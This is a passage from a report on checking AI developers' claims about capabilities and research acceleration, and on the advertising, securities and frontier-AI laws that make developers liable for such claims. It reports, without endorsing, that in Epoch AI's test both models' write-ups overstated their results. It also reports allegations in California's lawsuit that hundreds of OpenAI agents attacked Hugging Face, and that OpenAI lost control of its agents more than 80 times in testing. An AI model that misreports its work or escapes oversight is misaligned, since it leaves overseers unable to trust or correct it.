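3. As researchers find the easier improvements sooner, the remaining ones take more work. To keep up the faster pace for several months, Cotra estimates, they might need to work about ten times as fast.

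The result is close to what the staff reported, but Cotra calls it very uncertain, and different assumptions would change it a lot. Anthropic once made a very different estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post that questions an earlier figure for staff productivity, quotes Anthropic's view that doubling overall progress in this way would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it had observed. Ten times a fourfold gain would be about 40, whereas Cotra's figure is 10. Unless they define productivity gains differently, at least one of these estimates is badly wrong, so readers shouldn't treat staff surveys as a direct measure of research progress.

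### OpenAI's figures and Epoch AI's test

OpenAI measured its own progress by how often its agents complete research tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. The completion rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

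The success rate depends partly on which tasks people choose to hand over to agents. Staff may have learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, which would raise the rate even if the agents hadn't improved. Or they may have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the rate would understate the agents' improvement. An outsider would need the task records to tell which happened. The success rate also doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research is, because an agent may finish many easy tasks while the work that determines the pace still waits for a person.

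In October, Epoch AI tested a harder kind of research for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

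These low scores are consistent with METR's estimate. Epoch tested whether a model could make a discovery on its own, while Anthropic's researchers choose the problems and supervise the work. Anthropic also has stronger internal models than Fable 5. METR found that AI could not yet contribute on its own to the most important parts of training.

The measures also differ in who could check them:

| Measure | Reported result | Who could check it |
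|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times the earlier level | Someone with access to Anthropic's code records |
| Research work led by Claude | 26% in August | Someone who can see the work and rate it again |
| Speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff | About 12 times | Nobody directly, because it is a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from company records; outsiders can test only the released models |
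| OpenAI's research tasks | 46% completed in October | OpenAI, or an evaluator with its task records |
| Epoch AI's invention test | 15% and 2% of the human gain | Other researchers, if they have the test materials and the same models |

Epoch's test is the easiest for outsiders to repeat, but only while the models remain available. A newer model may have been trained on descriptions of the human method, so testers need a new discovery each time. Fable 5 also had restrictions on helping to build frontier language models, and anyone who repeats the test would have to find out whether they affect its score.

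### What a reader can conclude with and without trusting METR

A reader who trusts METR has good reason to believe that Anthropic's models are improving substantially faster than before, probably about twice as fast on tasks with clear answers. The reader should also think AI is probably the main cause, but with much less confidence. METR saw much more evidence than the published chart shows, and Anthropic let it state its main conclusions freely. But the reader also has to trust Anthropic's records to some extent, because METR did not run the unreleased models itself.

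Readers can check part of the claim without relying on METR. Using Epoch's public index, nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's released models improved faster from late 2025. That is evidence of faster progress, but not evidence that AI caused it. Readers still can't see the internal models' scores or the reasons for the 80% estimate.

A sceptic might ask whether METR was trying to please Anthropic. METR did criticise the company's public wording in August, and its estimate was slightly higher than the one Anthropic had made public. But investors might welcome news of faster progress, and Anthropic was about to go public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

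A second evaluator with the same files could test METR's judgement, but Anthropic would have to grant it access. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could let Congress see the unredacted evidence without Anthropic's permission.

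## Legal liability for false or unsupported claims

METR saw Anthropic's records because Anthropic allowed it to. A regulator can use a subpoena to get records without the company's permission, and an investor or competitor can get them through a lawsuit that goes far enough for a judge to order their disclosure. But no general US or EU law covers capability claims as such. Advertising law covers what a developer tells customers, securities law covers what it tells investors, and a few recent AI statutes cover what it tells the public and regulators about catastrophic risks.

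### Advertising law and the duty to have evidence first

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices by nearly every company that sells something in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has held since 1972 that advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Lawyers call this duty substantiation. A company that makes a claim without evidence breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

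How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that cites a particular kind of support, such as a test, must have it. If the developer of Model M advertised that M solves 80% of benchmark B, it would need benchmark results showing this. If it also claimed that M is "better than human experts", it would need a fair comparison with experts.

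The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and an order that the FTC finalised in 2025 bars it from comparing its chatbot to a human lawyer without evidence.

In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text showed an accuracy of 53%, little better than a coin toss. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. If the 98% came from tests on academic writing, Workado had advertised the tool's accuracy on one kind of text to customers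 who needed it for others, a mismatch that is also common with benchmarks.

Under the FTC's final order, Workado may not advertise how well its detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports for four years. The order includes no fine because the FTC usually can't impose one for a first deceptive claim, though it can negotiate a payment, as it did with DoNotPay. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088, so a company risks much more in fines if it exaggerates again than it did the first time.

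The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises clients that the FTC's standard of evidence for more complicated claims is still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The FTC can order a company to produce that information during an investigation, but customers can't, and the FTC normally keeps what it receives confidential.

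Competitors can sue a developer for false advertising under another federal law, the Lanham Act, and a judge can then order the developer to disclose its records to them. But a competitor generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, while the FTC can act if the developer lacked adequate evidence. In the EU, a directive on unfair commercial practices lets courts and authorities require a company to prove the factual claims it makes to consumers.

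These laws do little about vague praise. A developer can call M its "most helpful model yet" without testing the claim, because no customer could say what result would make it false.

### The Pieces settlement and a very small error rate

US states have similar advertising laws. Texas's law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). The state used the law to investigate Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

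Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. If the claimed rate of less than one severe hallucination in 100,000 referred to whole summaries, no more than about 54 of them should have contained one. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. They would also need a definition of "severe" that they all applied in the same way.

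Texas considered the figure "likely inaccurate". According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Texas imposed no fine. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, but Texas can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

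Because Texas and Pieces settled, no court determined the true rate. A hospital could learn from the settlement what to ask about the number, but not whether to believe it. The choice Texas gave Pieces is still a sensible model for other developers, because it lets a company keep advertising a metric if customers can find out what it measures or an auditor has checked it.

### Buyers who can insist on a test

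In its contract, a customer can also secure or give up the right to test a product. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a prominent law school that was about to license an AI product when it noticed a clause banning any "test or review". The school, which had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI, got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. This suggests other buyers could do the same if they read the terms.

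US government agencies have less freedom to sign such a clause. Budget office rules from 2025 require agencies to test high-impact AI systems in realistic conditions before use and to monitor them afterwards. Their contracts must allow this testing and monitoring. Ho and colleagues argue that older laws on government performance and purchasing already provide much of the authority for more rigorous evaluation, but that agencies lack money and independent evaluators. A supplier that lies to the government to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act.

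### Investor law and Anthropic's 90% figure

"AI washing" means exaggerating how much a company uses AI or what its AI can do. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, settled its first such cases with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after falsely saying that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

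Later cases dealt more directly with capability claims. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system. Presto said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he told investors AI completed more than 90% of purchases without human help, when the true share was close to zero and contract workers made the purchases by hand. Nate had raised more than $42 million.

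In all four cases, investigators could use ordinary company records to establish the facts, such as whether people took the orders. A dispute over whether M outperforms experts would be harder to settle, because both sides could produce credible specialists who disagreed about the test. The cases therefore show that the SEC will punish companies for inventing a capability, but they give little indication of what it would do if a company exaggerated one.

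In an October 2026 filing for a share offering, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company has published similar figures on its website, but statements in such a filing carry more legal risk. The SEC's general anti-fraud rule can apply to a blog post if investors would rely on the post when buying or selling shares. Investors who sue under that rule have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they themselves relied on it.

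The rules are stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Once the statement takes effect, buyers can sue over a false claim or misleading omission in it that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. They generally don't have to prove intent or reliance, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can use that defence, so they have good reason to ask for the evidence before they sign. Buyers can recover up to the offering price of their shares.

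SEC staff reviewing a company's filing can also ask the company to support a figure. The SEC usually publishes the staff's letters and the company's replies, but no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. An outsider could check them for an explanation of what "code contributions" means, although a company can ask the SEC to keep supporting material confidential.

The 90% figure therefore deserves more trust than the same number in a blog post. But like Anthropic's other code figures, it doesn't measure how much time Claude saved.

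### California, New York and the EU

Three recent laws apply directly to developers of the most powerful models. Two of them are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act. Both require developers to publish a framework, which is a written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
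|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; power to fine their developers since August 2026 |
| Who is bound | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers of similar models | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful |
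| Statements covered | Statements about catastrophic risk, its management and compliance with the developer's own framework | Statements in the required safety disclosures | Documents and answers given to regulators |
| Evidence that must exist | A published framework, a report with each new model and records of what the developer redacted | A published framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents on the model's design, training and testing |
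| Who can demand it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only on the subjects in the table. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage by certain means, such as a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would cover a claim that M cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but it would not normally cover the announcement that M solves 80% of benchmark B.

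A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This comes close to requiring evidence, since it is hard to show that a statement was reasonable without any. The defence also protects honest mistakes about a subject that nobody fully understands. For example, OpenAI judged that o3 was only "on the cusp" of helping novices with biological threats, and it could have been wrong about this without breaking such a law.

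The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one, though a developer that commits several violations could owe more.

Some of the most useful evidence goes only to regulators. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days, and the state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether a redacted passage supported the public claim.

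The EU's law lets developers keep even more from the public. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the AI Office gets most of their technical documentation only if it asks, and businesses that build on the model get a shorter version. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks signatories to send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most powerful models. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to reduce risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta refused.

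The Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can't use that power against an exaggerated press release, which is a matter for consumer law.

No regulator appears to have fined anyone under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models so far, and New York can't do so until next year. There has been at least one public accusation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thinks OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models in September. The group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so.

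### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and the company's statements about its safeguards. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements by businesses of any size on any subject. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but a court may count many violations.

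The state says that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and alleges that these assurances were misleading. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. But a court can order a company to produce its logs, which can confirm or refute a claim that it monitors its models.

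The investigation has already shown that a subpoena is useful but limited. Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number a company might never volunteer. But the office complains that its subpoenas produced little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

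A state that gets an inadequate response can ask a judge to enforce its subpoena, which an outside evaluator can't do. Enforcement can take months or years, though, and by then the developer may have replaced the models in question several times.

### Employees as a source of evidence

Investigators can't request a document they don't know about, and often only employees know that it exists. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

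These protections leave out most staff, including an engineer who sees a colleague inflate a benchmark score. They also don't cover reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who thinks a company has deceived investors can report it to the SEC, and companies are banned from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

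OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team, which became public on 1 October 2026, shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

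OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it could no longer trust them. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish details or connect the dismissals to METR or the attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said its decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

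The researchers gave their account on 8 October in a four-page letter and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. All three denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to the press.

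An outsider can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and privacy or employment law may limit what it can say about former staff. But OpenAI hasn't released enough for anyone to check its account, and the researchers' account is also partial. METR might be able to say what Korbak shared with it, but not what OpenAI's internal rules allowed.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work, and it announced a new agreement with METR in November. The effect on staff is harder to see, but employees who work with evaluators now have reason to seek written approval for everything they share, and cautious employees will share less. A developer could reduce their fear by agreeing in writing beforehand which staff may discuss which subjects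 with an evaluator, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal connected with such discussions.

### The unpublished US testing framework

According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the US government also has a secret framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions such as classified information and trade secrets. It then sued to obtain the records.

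The government soon produced 132 pages, but had redacted nearly all of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. As of mid-September, Protect Democracy expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more. Its lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that reviewing AI in secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

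The government has the same good reasons as developers to keep test questions about weapons secret. It is much harder to justify hiding which risks the tests cover, who decides, or what happens to a model that fails. If the government hid those facts, a developer could truthfully announce that its model had passed a government review, but customers wouldn't know what the review covered.

### Whether liability makes developers say less

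Companies often object that legal risk discourages openness, and the Pieces case partly supports them. If Pieces had never published an error rate, Texas would have had no rate to challenge, but hospitals would have known even less about the product. Advertising law is also stricter about precise claims than vague ones, so a careful lawyer might replace "80% on benchmark B" with "excellent performance". Wan and colleagues suspected that fear of legal risk already limits what companies publish about risks.

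But readers aren't always worse off without a claim. Workado's customers would have been better informed if they had never seen the 98% figure. Both Workado and Pieces can still publish numbers that they are able to support or explain.

Liability can also make a company disclose more, where the law punishes misleading omissions. By early November, Anthropic had warned prospective investors more clearly about how much AI was speeding up its research than it had warned the public in August. Its models had improved in the meantime, so the law may not explain the whole difference. But a company selling shares would take a serious legal risk by omitting a development of that size, and no comparable rule applied to the August wording.

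The objection is more convincing for voluntary promises. SB 53 fines large developers that break their own frameworks, and the Midas Project's accusation depends on what OpenAI had promised to publish. A developer could avoid such accusations by promising less in the next version of its framework, because the law lists the subjects a framework must address but leaves much of the detail to the company. Developers could also cut back their White House Accord pledges and their promises of access for evaluators if courts began to enforce them.

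If lawmakers required every developer to report the model snapshot, the number of attempts and the source of any human comparison, no developer could reduce its legal risk by leaving these facts out. The good-faith defence in SB 53 lowers the risk for a developer that reports an honest estimate and later corrects it. Neither rule would deter a company that decides the fine is worth paying.

There is little direct evidence of how developers have responded to the new laws. The 2025 Transparency Index describes what companies disclosed before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline. To measure the law's effect, researchers would have to score the same indicators again and compare developers the law covers with those it doesn't, because companies also change what they publish for commercial reasons.
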